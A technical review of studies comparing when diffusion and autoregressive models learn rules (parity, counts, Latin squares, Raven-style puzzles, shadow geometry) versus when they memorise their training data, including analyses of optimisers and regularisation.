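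One square could be a special case, so they also measured basins along straight lines from 30 training images, at σ = 0.5. At step 14,000, the basins of a training image and its invalid neighbour each covered half of the line between them. At step 119,000, the training image's basin covered more than half of that line, but still only half of the line to a valid unseen neighbour. At step 492,000, it covered more than half of both lines.

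One would expect this last change if the network is approaching the exact fit, in which b, like (+,−,−) in the three-bit example, has no basin of its own.

Both changes were strongest at noise levels between about 0.1 or 0.2 and 2, comparable to the distances between neighbouring images. The frequency of sign errors explains why the rule is useful there. At σ = 0.2, noise changes the sign of a bit only about once in 3.5 million cases, so the denoiser can read every bit directly without the rule. At σ = 0.5, noise changes 2.3% of the signs, or 0.8 per image on average. A group with one wrong sign has odd parity, which reveals the error, and the wrong bit is probably the one closest to zero. At σ = 2, noise changes 31% of the signs, too many for parity to correct.

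The gap between training and held-out loss first appeared at noise levels σ between 0.5 and 1, then spread to lower and higher σ. Like the earlier split between random and valid images, it appeared in the loss before it affected the generated images. This is plausible because each image is produced by many denoising steps, and a small change in the denoiser may not change the final image.

The basins also explain why a few images become invalid late in training. A path to a training image can pass close to an invalid corner. If the noise falls too low while the path is there, the path ends at that corner, because at low noise the denoiser still pulls every point to its nearest corner, valid or not. These images were usually valid again at the next check.

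The state at step 14,000, where each bit is correct on its own but the bits are unrelated, may be a common stage of training. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that denoisers trained on symbols tended to generate each symbol independently and so missed the grammar connecting them, even when the denoisers were transformers, which can use the whole input. They also analysed how a two-layer network trains on parity data and found an explanation for the same bias. On this account, networks can behave as if they saw only part of each sample even when they have access to all of it. Based on the parity runs, such a network may lose this bias with further training when G is small.

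### Why a count is easier than a product

The rule "exactly K of the 36 bits are +1" involves every bit in the image, as parity does at G = 36. Wang and colleagues trained the six-layer network on this rule for seven values of K from 3 to 18. It learned the rule in about 1,000 steps, as fast as parity in groups of two, and the value of K made little difference. It learned even faster when each row had to contain exactly K positive bits. So a rule isn't slow to learn just because it covers many bits.

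They explain the difference with *energy functions*, which are low for images that satisfy a rule and high for others. At low noise, the ideal score points downhill on such a function. Theirs has the form

E(x) = ½ Σᵢ (xᵢ² − 1)² + λ·R(x),

where λ is a positive constant. The first term is zero when every coordinate is +1 or −1. Its slope at each coordinate depends only on that coordinate, which fits with the networks learning to output bits within a few hundred steps. The second term R expresses the rule, and its slope with respect to x₁ is what the network has to compute for the first bit:

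| Rule | R(x) | Slope with respect to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in one group | ½(x₁x₂⋯x_G − 1)² | (x₁x₂⋯x_G − 1)·x₂x₃⋯x_G |
| Exactly K bits on | ½(x₁ + … + x₃₆ − c)², with c = 2K − 36 | x₁ + … + x₃₆ − c |

The count is a sum of all 36 bits, with the same slope for each. With K = 18, for instance, the bits of a valid image add up to zero, so each bit equals minus the sum of the other 35. A network can represent that with a single linear function, and each of those 35 bits contributes a little to the answer on its own.

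For parity, each bit equals the product of the others in its group, and none of those others gives any information about it on its own. *When rule learning breaks* adds that attention compares tokens in pairs. If each token attends to one other, a layer can multiply only two bits, so a longer product needs several layers. This is consistent with the advantage of deeper networks. A one-layer transformer can also express parity for a fixed G, as Wang and colleagues point out, but training has trouble finding the solution.

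An energy function is only one way to write a rule, though. Parity depends only on whether the number of −1s is even, so it can also be written as a function of the bits' sum. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a network with one hidden layer that computes the parity of k bits from k thresholds on their sum. The product in the formula therefore can't fully explain why parity is hard.

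One of the count experiments indicates that learning speed depends on more than which images are valid. Each row of six bits could have 0, 2, 4 or 6 bits equal to +1. Such a row also has an even number of −1s, so the valid images are exactly those of parity in groups of six. Yet Wang and colleagues report that the networks learned all their row-count rules within about 10,000 steps, far fewer than parity took.

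They don't discuss this coincidence, but the frequencies probably explain it. Their description suggests that they first draw each row's count from the list. If the four counts are equally likely, half of all rows are entirely + or entirely −, compared with one in sixteen under parity, and two bits in the same row agree 73% of the time instead of 50%. The model can then start learning the rule from correlations between pairs of bits. How quickly a model learns the same set of valid images apparently depends on how often each one occurs. This supports Favero and colleagues, who trace the difficulty of a rule to the correlations it leaves in the data. It also means that "rule complexity" describes the population distribution, not just the constraint.

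### Latin squares and Sudoku

Wang and colleagues also tried rules closer to ordinary puzzles. In a 6 × 6 Latin square, each of six symbols appears exactly once in every row and column. Their Sudoku also requires each 2 × 3 block to contain all six symbols. There are about 813 million Latin squares of this size, and 28 million of them (3.5%) also satisfy the block condition. The training sets again had 4,096 examples.

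When only the rows had to contain every symbol, the network learned the rule in about 1,000 steps. With full Latin squares, it got the rows right first and the columns much later. The share of completely valid squares rose gradually and stayed further below 100% than it did for easy parity. To compare these puzzles, Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold for τ_rule to 85%. The row and column conditions are equally simple, so the delay must come from having to satisfy both at once.

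The network reached high validity more reliably on Sudoku than on Latin squares, although Sudoku has one more condition and should be harder. It also copied the most on Sudoku late in training, so some of the late validity may come from copies. The comparison is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues made the Latin squares by permuting the rows, columns and symbols of a cyclic square, which can't produce every Latin square. A model could therefore produce a valid square that its training distribution never would.

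These puzzles also show that τ_mem depends on more than N and the network. When each symbol was a single number between −1 and 1, copying began at about the usual time. When each symbol was a list of five 0s and a single 1, there was much less copying, and for most of the puzzles it never reached the threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second encoding puts valid squares further apart, so the basin of a training square must expand further before it takes in a neighbour. Two Latin squares can differ in as few as four cells, so the smallest possible distance between them is 0.8 in the first encoding and 2.8 in the second. The constant 35 in the formula for τ_mem is therefore specific to these bit images and this training set-up.

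### Other optimisers, larger models and natural rules

The results best fit the view that models learn the distribution first, as long as the rule can be learned quickly enough. Training does not guarantee this order, because τ_mem does not depend on the rule. If the rule is hard enough, the model memorises before learning it, or never learns it, and goes from generating new images that break the rule to copying training images that follow it. How far this conclusion extends depends on factors that the parity study held fixed.

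One of them is the optimiser. In *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) trained the same U-Net on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with three optimisers. For each, they recorded when FID reached a fixed target and when 5% of the generated images were copies of training images. Muon, the newest of the three, rescales each update so that all directions in a weight matrix change by similar amounts.

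| Optimiser | Good images by | Copying from |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 16,000 steps | Not within 200,000 |
| AdamW | 14,000 steps | 124,000 steps |
| Muon | 8,000 steps | 28,000 steps |

Muon halved the time taken to learn the rule compared with SGD, but brought copying forward far more. With 10,000 images, copying under Muon began at 96,000 steps, only 3.4 times as many as with a fifth as many images. In a simplified model with fixed features, the memorisation time grew in proportion to N under plain gradient descent, but only as about N^0.2 under Muon in one set of runs. A likely reason is that Muon's rescaling largely offsets the small gradients that, according to Favero and colleagues, delay memorisation.

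Wang, Wang and Cai used this by starting with Muon and gradually switching to momentum once the images were good enough. The model began copying training samples at 174,000 steps, with no delay in reaching the quality target. Nobody has yet tried this on group parity, which would show whether Muon also speeds up learning hard rules or only speeds up copying.

Zhang and Liu's results give some reason for doubt. They trained small classifiers to output the parity of k noisy bits, with 8,192 labelled examples. SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon all exceeded 97% accuracy on unseen examples up to k = 8. At k = 10 they reached 85%, 78% and 75%, and from k = 13 all three were close to chance, although a perfect decoder would still have been right more than 90% of the time. Changing the optimiser shifted the limit by a bit or two but didn't remove it. Muon might have scored higher at an even lower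 learning rate, because it did best at the lowest one they tried. A classifier also has an easier task than a denoiser, because it is given the answer as a label and all its inputs matter.

In another of their tasks, 3,044 of 3,124 inputs were irrelevant, and on the hardest examples no optimiser did better than chance. Freezing the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs raised accuracy on these examples to about 70%. For a denoiser with G = 6, 30 of the other 35 bits are irrelevant to any given bit. If a similar restriction allowed the diffusion models to learn larger groups, it would show that the irrelevant bits, and not only the long product, make those groups hard to learn.

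The training objective could also matter. In *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026) trained a small transformer on parity by hiding some of the bits and having it predict them. They divided this objective into a part that teaches the network the relevant features and a part that acts as a regulariser, and found that the objective changes how the network learns the rule. The rule determines a hidden bit only if every other bit in its group is visible. When half of the bits are hidden at random, this is true of one in 32 hidden bits for groups of six, so the amount of masking should strongly affect how fast a model learns. GPT-style models trained on Wang and colleagues' data also had a separate τ_rule and τ_mem, and reached both earlier than diffusion models did.

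The experiment could also be run on larger models. The diffusion transformers in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) have between 1.3 and 15 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as the largest parity network. If greater depth keeps increasing the group size a network can learn, such models might learn groups of nine or twelve. They would probably also memorise sooner, so the experiment would need a much larger training set to give them time to learn the rule first.

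With natural images, it's hard even to observe both times in one run. Marion and Wu struggled to find a set-up in which a model first generates good images and then memorises within a feasible amount of training. Small training sets lead to copies, and large ones delay copying past the end of the run. If most practical models stop training before they would memorise, as Marion and Wu think, τ_mem hardly matters for them, and whether their new images obey a rule depends on whether the run reaches τ_rule.

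Models may be unable to learn some natural rules for reasons unrelated to parity. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025), models learned that the sun and a shadow belong on opposite sides of an object, but not exactly how the shadow's length depends on the sun's height. That relation involves only a few quantities and no long product. The paper's theory attributes the remaining error to a mismatch between the denoising objective and the rule, and predicts that the error stays constant. If so, a model could have a wide innovation window in which all the shadows it generates are slightly the wrong length.

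## Do diffusion and autoregressive models differ?

Diffusion and autoregressive models both copy their training set at the lowest possible training loss, but they may approach that point differently. In November 2024, Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky compared the two directly on rule-governed data. Their networks were small and are now dated (the GPT-2 design is from 2019, and the best-performing version had roughly 170 million parameters), so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The comparison is still informative because both families learned from the same puzzles and a program could check every output.

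### Puzzles with 40 rules

The puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that shows a 3 × 3 grid of panels with the last one missing. Each panel has nine positions, and each position is empty or holds an object with a shape, a size and a colour. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky coded each object as three integers instead of drawing it, and used (−1, −1, −1) for an empty position. A puzzle is therefore an array of 3 × 9 × 9 = 243 integers.

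Each of the 40 rules applies a relation to a property, such as the number of objects in a panel. Under "XOR, shape", the third panel has the shapes that appear in exactly one of the first two. If the first panel contains circles and triangles and the second contains triangles and squares, the third must contain circles and squares. All three rows follow the same rule, but a model cannot identify it from the first two panels of a row alone, so it has to use the other rows. The standard training set had 4,000 puzzles for each of 35 rules. The other five rules never appeared in training.

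The diffusion models were a U-Net and two kinds of transformer, DiT and SiT, which have nearly the same architecture but different training objectives. They treated the integers as continuous numbers, and their outputs were rounded at the end. The autoregressive models were GPT-2 and Mamba, a sequence model without attention. They predicted each puzzle panel by panel, one object at a time.

The models generated whole puzzles from scratch and filled in the last panel of 50 unseen puzzles per rule. The score for each task is the share of puzzles that came out consistent.

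| Task | Diffusion | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a consistent puzzle | 70.9% (SiT-S) | 34.6% (GPT2-M) |
| Complete the last panel | 45.2% (DiT-S) | 62.4% (GPT2-M) |

Model size doesn't explain the result in the first row, since GPT2-M has twice as many layers as SiT-S and is twice as wide. DiT also generated consistent puzzles more often than a GPT-2 with the same width and number of layers, trained for the same number of steps.

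The two families also failed on different rules. Diffusion models rarely generated consistent puzzles for logical rules such as "XOR, shape", while GPT-2 did badly on rules about the number or position of objects. GPT-2's failures may be partly due to a design choice, which is that it predicts an object's shape, size and colour separately. If a position is equally likely to be empty or filled, each of the three values is −1 (empty) half the time, independently of the others, so all three agree only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, GPT-2 produces an object with some of its properties missing. This would mostly affect rules that depend on which positions are filled.

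### Why completing a panel favours GPT-2

The missing panel is always the last one, so for GPT-2 the task is ordinary generation with the first 72 objects given. A diffusion model learns to denoise whole puzzles, so it needs a special sampler to keep the eight known panels fixed. GPT-2 would need one too if the first panel were missing instead. With RePaint, a common method that holds the known values in place while the rest evolves, DiT-S completed 26.1% of the panels correctly. The 45.2% in the table comes from the same network with the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, which tracks many candidate puzzles and gives more weight to those that fit the known panels. The score therefore depends heavily on the sampler, and a better one might narrow the gap with GPT-2 further.

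It is also unclear how GPT-2 filled in the panel. The main text says it sampled values at random from its predicted probabilities, but the appendix says it always took the most probable value, which would usually give a higher score.

In both families, models tended to be better at generating the rules they were better at completing. The correlation across rules was 0.84 for DiT-S and 0.59 for GPT2-M, so the two tasks probably rely on some of the same knowledge. On the five held-out rules, diffusion models' completion accuracy roughly matched or beat both chance and GPT-2. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky interpret this as better generalisation to new rules, but the evidence is weak because the models never generated a consistent puzzle for any of these rules.

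### Harmless and harmful overlap

Of the panels DiT-S generated, 34% had a copy in the training set, but about as many matched the unseen control set, so this overlap does not indicate memorisation. None of the 800,000 puzzles it generated contained a copied row.

Of the puzzles GPT2-M generated, 4.1% had a copy in the training set, as did 14.9% of rows and 26.8% of panels. Its matches with the training and control sets rose together for about 250,000 steps. It then began to memorise, and matches with the training set became more common than matches with the control set. GPT2-M had fewer matching panels than DiT-S although only GPT2-M memorised, so comparing the raw shares of matching panels would have wrongly suggested that DiT-S memorised more.

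The copies also inflate GPT-2's consistency score, because every training puzzle is consistent. At most 30.5% of its puzzles (34.6% − 4.1%) were both consistent and new.

### More puzzles per rule

Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky repeated the training with 400, 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 puzzles per rule. With 400, both diffusion and autoregressive models failed to complete panels. Rule learning appeared at around 4,000. With more puzzles, diffusion models improved at both completing panels and generating consistent puzzles. GPT-2 also improved at completing panels, up to a ceiling, but it generated consistent puzzles less often as the training set grew, and the smaller GPT-2 declined faster.

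They mention an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that errors compound, as a possible reason for GPT-2's trouble with whole puzzles. An autoregressive model can't go back and correct a mistake, and everything it generates afterwards depends on that mistake. The published figures allow a rough check. The third panel of each row has to complete the rule. If GPT2-M got each of these panels right 62.4% of the time, it would get all three right in 24% of puzzles and the last two right in 39%. Its expected score should lie between these, because any rule will do for the first row. It scored 34.6%, so compounding could explain the low score.

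Compounding errors can't easily explain why GPT-2's consistency declines with more data. If GPT-2 predicts panels more accurately, it should make fewer errors to compound. Copying is a more likely cause. GPT-2 trained for a million steps of 64 puzzles, which is roughly 4,000 passes over the smallest training set but about four over the largest. A model that reproduces its training puzzles scores well on consistency and badly on new panels, as GPT-2 did with little data. With more data it would copy less, so its consistency score would fall. Counting the copied puzzles at each training-set size would test this.

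### Parity strings one bit at a time

In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on the same 36-bit parity strings as their diffusion models. The main GPT had six layers and the same width as the six-layer diffusion network. For groups of up to six bits, it also learned the rule first and memorised later, but it did both much faster. Across all group sizes, memorisation began at

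τ_mem ≈ 2.1·N^0.97.

For 4,096 training strings, this gives about 6,700 steps for the GPT, compared with about 460,000 for diffusion. Both used batches of 256, so when copying began, the GPT had trained on each string about 420 times and the diffusion network about 29,000 times. Group size again made little difference, and separate fits gave between 5,300 and 9,300 steps. A GPT with twice the layers and width began copying after about half as many steps.

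The GPT's innovation window is therefore much shorter than the diffusion model's. For groups of three, it can't be longer than the GPT's memorisation time of about 5,300 steps, while the diffusion model's lasts about 450,000. The GPT learns everything faster, which explains part of the gap, so the ratio of memorisation time to rule-learning time may be a better comparison. In the diffusion model, memorisation begins about 50 times later than rule learning. To match that, the GPT would have to learn the rule within about 100 steps, but the first check of its output came at around step 500.

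The GPT also shifted to copying more suddenly. The share of its outputs that were copies of training samples rose to 100% within a few thousand steps, whereas the diffusion network was still generating many new strings at the end of its million-step run. Early stopping would therefore require checking a GPT far more often.

The GPT probably learns the rule quickly in part because it predicts the bits in a fixed order. With groups of six, parity determines only the last bit of each group from the bits before it, so the GPT has six products to learn. A denoiser has to estimate every bit from the other five in its group, so it has 36 products to learn.

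### Which bits the GPT memorises

Memorisation also shows up at particular positions in the string. With groups of six and 4,096 training strings, the loss on training strings fell below the loss on unseen valid strings at every position after about the 11th.

The number of possible contexts explains why the gap starts there. To predict the 11th bit, the GPT uses the ten before it. Parity fixes the sixth, so the other nine are free and have 512 possible patterns, each shared by about eight training strings. By the 15th bit, the context contains 12 free bits and has 4,096 possible patterns, so on average only one training string matches. From there on, a model can continue the string from memory. Hunt and colleagues derived the same threshold, log₂ N bits, for image patches.

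Wang and colleagues suggest that a GPT memorises faster because it sees exactly the same prefixes on every pass. A diffusion model sees each string with fresh noise, which would act as *data augmentation*, the practice of training on altered copies of each sample. Diffusion steps wasted on noise levels where there is nothing to memorise could explain a slowdown by a factor of about two, not 70. Nearly 60% of the noise levels drawn in training fell between 0.2 and 2, where the gap between training and held-out loss appeared.

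Compounding errors matter little here because a mistake in one parity group doesn't affect the others. In a Raven-style puzzle, by contrast, a mistake in the first row changes what the next two rows have to satisfy.

### Many passes over the same text

If noise works as data augmentation, diffusion should also have an advantage when text is scarce and models must train on it many times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained 100 autoregressive and 100 masked diffusion models on 25 to 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes.

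After one pass over 100 million tokens, at the model size that earlier scaling laws recommend, the diffusion model had a much higher held-out loss than the autoregressive model (10.65 against 7.07). With more passes, diffusion did better. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 and then got worse. Repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about 100 passes with diffusion, but only for about four with autoregressive training. The computation diffusion needs to match autoregressive training grows as the 2.17th power of the number of tokens in the training set, so doubling the text multiplies it by about 4.5.

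Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover at a larger scale. A one-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion different tokens did about as well on benchmarks as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. The crossover came later with more data and earlier with larger models. Diffusion models also overfitted, but much later, and needed over 100 times as much training computation to reach their best performance.

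Both groups then looked for the cause by altering autoregressive training, with different results. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that hiding some of the input tokens or randomly dropping attention weights didn't improve the held-out loss. But training on the tokens in more orders steadily lowered it, and with 16 orders it came close to diffusion's. This fits the idea that repeated prefixes are the problem, since a new order gives each token a new context. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the input helped considerably but left a wide gap. They attribute the rest to diffusion's use of every possible order and to its greater computation.

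### Weight decay removes most of the gap

Later work suggests that much of the difference arose because the autoregressive models in these comparisons had too little regularisation for so many passes over the data. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over three billion tokens. The table gives their average accuracy on six benchmarks.

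| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with input tokens hidden as in diffusion | 48.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Hiding tokens accounts for over 90% of diffusion's advantage here, which supports the augmentation idea, but ordinary regularisation did better than either diffusion or hiding tokens. How the tokens are hidden also matters. Gao and colleagues hid a randomly chosen share of the tokens in each text, anywhere from none to all. A fixed share of 10% didn't fully prevent overfitting, while 30% and 50% did. Such differences may explain why the earlier groups disagreed about whether hiding tokens helps.

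*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tuned the autoregressive models more thoroughly and gave the diffusion models the same strong weight decay. These are the held-out losses on 100 million tokens of web text.

| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Masked diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
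| Masked diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| The same, plus hidden tokens | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

With weight decay at 0.1, the usual value and the one used in both 2025 comparisons, diffusion models have clearly lower losses than autoregressive models. With weight decay 8 to 16 times as high, the autoregressive models have slightly lower losses and take much less compute to train. At 257 million parameters, the autoregressive model with strong weight decay made 16 passes through the text, while the diffusion model with weak weight decay needed 483 to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher.

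Most of the gap in the earlier comparisons evidently came from weak regularisation. The last two rows don't prove that autoregressive models are better, because a masked diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on the quantity that an autoregressive model's loss measures exactly, and Xu and colleagues didn't tune the other diffusion settings.

Part of the augmentation effect remains, because adding a second loss on inputs with hidden tokens lowered the autoregressive loss further. This reduction grew with model size, from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that it has about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text.

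*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such changes on a model with 150 million parameters, trained on 75 million tokens. Without augmentation, the best held-out loss was 4.015, after 16 passes. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered it to 3.841. Hiding them instead gave 3.910, as did reading half the texts from right to left. The best combination reached 3.805. Weight decay was only 0.033, so stronger regularisation alone might have achieved some of these gains.

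The best mix of autoregressive and diffusion training seems to depend on how often the text repeats. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trained each model on both objectives and found that the best share of autoregressive training was 98.4% for one pass over the data, 75% for 32 passes and 12.5% for 128.

The parity experiments partly agree with this work. The GPTs normally used a weight decay of 0.01. For groups of six, Wang and colleagues found that raising it to 0.3 made memorisation happen much later and gave the widest window between rule learning and memorisation, while values of 1 and above also slowed rule learning. Weight decay did not help their diffusion models in this way. So some of the 70-fold difference in memorisation time is probably due to weak regularisation of the GPT, though nobody has shown that tuning can remove all of it.

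### Held-out loss and copying

These language studies measured held-out loss and benchmark scores, which are only indirect evidence about copying. Ni and colleagues found that one of their autoregressive models kept getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones even after its held-out loss had begun to rise. The model had become overconfident, which greatly increases the loss, but it was still learning something useful.

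Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that, given the same opening text, diffusion language models reproduced much less personal information from their training data than autoregressive models did. But some of this difference may come from the sampler. They also prove that a diffusion model becomes more likely to reproduce a training text verbatim when it generates in finer steps, the finest being one token at a time.

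Suppose a masked diffusion model has memorised three of the four three-bit strings with even parity: (+,+,+), (−,−,+) and (−,+,−). If it fills in one bit at a time, every output is a copy. If it fills in all three at once, it draws each bit independently, and only 44% of its outputs are copies. Another 52% have odd parity, and the remaining 4% are the missing valid string. The network is the same in both cases, and nearly all the new strings break the rule. A low copying rate is therefore little evidence that a diffusion language model has learned the rule unless its outputs are also valid.

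*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) compares one model of each kind, both trained on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories. The autoregressive model began to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000. The diffusion model's stories were also more varied: 93.4% had a unique five-word opening, whereas 99.8% of the autoregressive model's stories began with the same word. But the diffusion model made more grammatical mistakes, so some of its extra variety may have come from those mistakes.

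### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies settles which family learns rules better from limited data. The Raven-style study counted both copies and valid outputs but trained each model with only one set of hyperparameters. The language studies tuned regularisation more carefully but had no rule to check outputs against.

A fair comparison would tune weight decay, dropout and learning rate separately for each family and amount of data. It would then compare the highest share of samples that are both valid and new in each run. A comparison at equal steps mostly reflects speed, because after 100,000 steps on 4,096 parity strings, a GPT has long since memorised its training set while a diffusion model is still well inside its innovation window. The results should also include the computation each model used, since diffusion often needs far more passes.

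The tasks should not depend on the order of generation. In the Raven-style puzzles, this means removing a panel at random instead of always the last one, and letting GPT-2 predict an object's three properties jointly. For masked diffusion, it means reporting validity and copying for several different numbers of sampling steps.

To separate the effect of noise from that of repeated prefixes, one could train three well-regularised models on the same parity strings: a GPT with a fixed bit order, a GPT with a new random bit order on every pass, and a masked diffusion model. If repeated prefixes cause the early memorisation, the random-order GPT should memorise about as late as the diffusion model. It might also learn the rule more slowly, because any bit in a group could come last.

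## Do new and valid samples show that the rule was learned?

In most of the experiments so far, a model counts as having learned a rule if its samples are valid and new. Some researchers think that is all a generator has to do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, define the task as producing new strings in an unknown language, given some examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, hold that a model that has learned a physical law should also predict correctly in situations unlike any in its training data.

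The stricter demand is reasonable, because a model can produce new, valid samples without having learned the rule. It might rearrange pieces of its training samples, as in the patch mosaics, follow a rule that is only roughly right, or imitate the closest training sample.

### New images from old groups

Wang and colleagues checked whether the generated parity images rearranged pieces of the training images. For groups of up to 12 bits, nearly every valid group their diffusion models generated also occurred in the training set. New groups appeared at larger sizes, but they were valid about as often as random bits would be. They conclude that the new images come mainly from recombining memorised groups, which they call "combinatorial creativity".

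This evidence is much weaker once we count the available groups. The table is calculated for 4,096 training images, and a pattern counts as seen if it occurs in any position.

| Group size G | Valid patterns | Groups in the training set | Patterns seen | Did models learn the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 49,152 | All | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 36,864 | All | Yes |
| 6 | 32 | 24,576 | All | In some runs |
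| 9 | 256 | 16,384 | All | No |
| 12 | 2,048 | 12,288 | 99.8% | No |
| 18 | 131,072 | 8,192 | 6% | No |

At G = 12, even a perfect learner would hardly ever produce a new group, and at G = 9 and below no new groups are left. A model could show that it can produce new groups only at sizes where it had failed to learn the rule.

For small groups, it isn't clear what the two sides disagree about. Only four three-bit patterns have the required parity, so a network that stores them computes the same function as one that multiplies signs. The network still has to discover which bits belong together and that the groups vary independently. It did this from 4,096 images out of 16.8 million, so it did generalise.

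Withholding a pattern on purpose wouldn't help much. With G = 4, each pattern should occur about 4,600 times in the training set. If one never occurs, it is sensible to conclude that the rule forbids it, so generating it would be a mistake. An absence is uninformative only if there are more valid patterns than groups in the training set, and parity then becomes too hard to learn.

The counting rules avoid this problem. If exactly 18 of the 36 bits must be +1, every part of the image depends on the rest. Exchanging the top halves of two valid images gives another valid image only 18% of the time, and choosing every bit at random does so 13% of the time. Yet over 90% of the diffusion network's images were valid after it trained on 4,096 of the about 9 billion valid images, long before it began to copy training images. Pasting together pieces of training images can't explain that rate. The counting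 result is therefore better evidence of rule learning than the parity result, although parity is the main subject of the study.

### Six dots and new combinations

Image researchers met the same problem before diffusion models were common. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on images with exactly six dots, and the networks drew between four and nine. They also studied how models combine attributes. One of their datasets contained coloured discs that varied in size, position and the share of red, with about 2,000 possible combinations. On data like this, models trained on a small set of combinations copied them, while models trained on a larger set also produced new ones.

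The change depended on the number of combinations and hardly on the number of images or the size of the network. Networks with 3 million and 24 million parameters gave nearly identical results, as did training sets half or twice as large. This doesn't fit the capacity view well, though diffusion models may behave differently from these older generators.

In another test, one shape appeared in only about a quarter of the possible colours in the training data, while the other shapes could have any colour. With 16 combinations of shape and colour, the model mostly kept to this restriction. With 81, it drew the shape in all the colours almost equally often. The shape's total frequency stayed about right, so the model had replaced some of its permitted colours with colours it never had in training.

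This would have looked like successful generalisation if every colour had been allowed. But the training sets in these experiments had at least 100,000 images, so the missing colours were good evidence of a restriction that the model did not learn.

*Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) used images with four, five and seven dots as examples of what a generative adversarial network should not produce. After that, the number of dots in its images stayed at six. A network of this kind can therefore represent the exact count, so limited capacity doesn't seem to explain why training on correct examples alone didn't produce it.

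### Shadows of slightly the wrong length

Unlike a count, which is either right or wrong, a length can be almost right. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues designed four tasks, each with a coarse rule and an exact one.

| Picture | Coarse rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides of the pole | Sun, top of the pole and tip of the shadow on one line |
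| Two rectangles seen in perspective | The nearer one is taller | Heights in a ratio set by their distances |
| Two touching circles | Different radii | Radii in the ratio √2 |
| Two squares | The lower one is larger | Sides in the ratio 1.5 |

They trained a U-Net on 32 × 32 pixel pictures, using 4,000 for the first task and 2,000 for each of the other three. They then generated 2,000 pictures per task and used a program to locate and measure the objects. In 25% to 42% of the pictures, depending on the task, the program couldn't find all the objects. Of the remaining pictures across all four tasks, one broke a coarse rule.

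The model did much worse on the exact rules. For the shadows, the program computed a ratio that equals 1 when the three points lie on a line. Only 10 pictures had a ratio within 0.01 of 1. Those 10 were not close to any training picture, so the model hadn't simply copied them.

The 1% tolerance is very strict for pictures of this size. A shadow is at most about 16 pixels long, so the tolerance is at most about 0.16 pixels. The program enlarges each picture fourfold before measuring, but its smallest step is still a quarter of an original pixel, which is larger than the tolerance. Rounding alone could therefore make some correct pictures fail, so the natural baseline is the share of training pictures that pass the same test.

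The tolerance alone doesn't explain the low pass rate. If the ratios had scattered around 1 with a standard deviation of 20%, about 4% of the measurable pictures would have passed, but under 1% did. The model's ratios were probably systematically off as well as noisy. Han and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the two products that the rule makes equal. R² was nearly 1 for training pictures and 0.85 for generated ones. For the circles, R² for the generated pictures was only 0.57.

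In the shadow task, R² rose from 0.19 at 200 epochs of training to 0.85 at 400, and was still about 0.85 at 4,000. Ten times as many pictures, larger images and transformers with up to 130 million parameters also made little difference. So the model settles on an approximation of the rule, unlike the model trained on parity in groups of six, which memorises its samples when trained for longer.

The exact rule is also simpler than it looks. The recipe for the training data always sets the sun twice as high as the pole, so the shadow's length equals the sun's horizontal distance from the pole. The model only had to put the top of the pole halfway between the sun and the tip of the shadow.

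Han and colleagues blame the training objective, and prove that a simple two-layer network keeps a constant error on a rule that links two patches of an image. But their network processes each patch with separate neurons, so its output for one patch can't depend on the other, whatever the training objective. They also show that the true score satisfies the rule, and the true score minimises the population denoising loss. The error therefore seems to come more from this network than from denoising in general.

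A weak signal is a more plausible cause. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pictures that obey the exact rule from those that obey only the coarse one, and the classifiers were right only 60% to 80% of the time. Steering the diffusion model with such a classifier raised R² for the shadows from 0.85 to 0.90. An error of a fraction of a pixel adds very little to the squared error summed over the whole image, so training does little to remove it.

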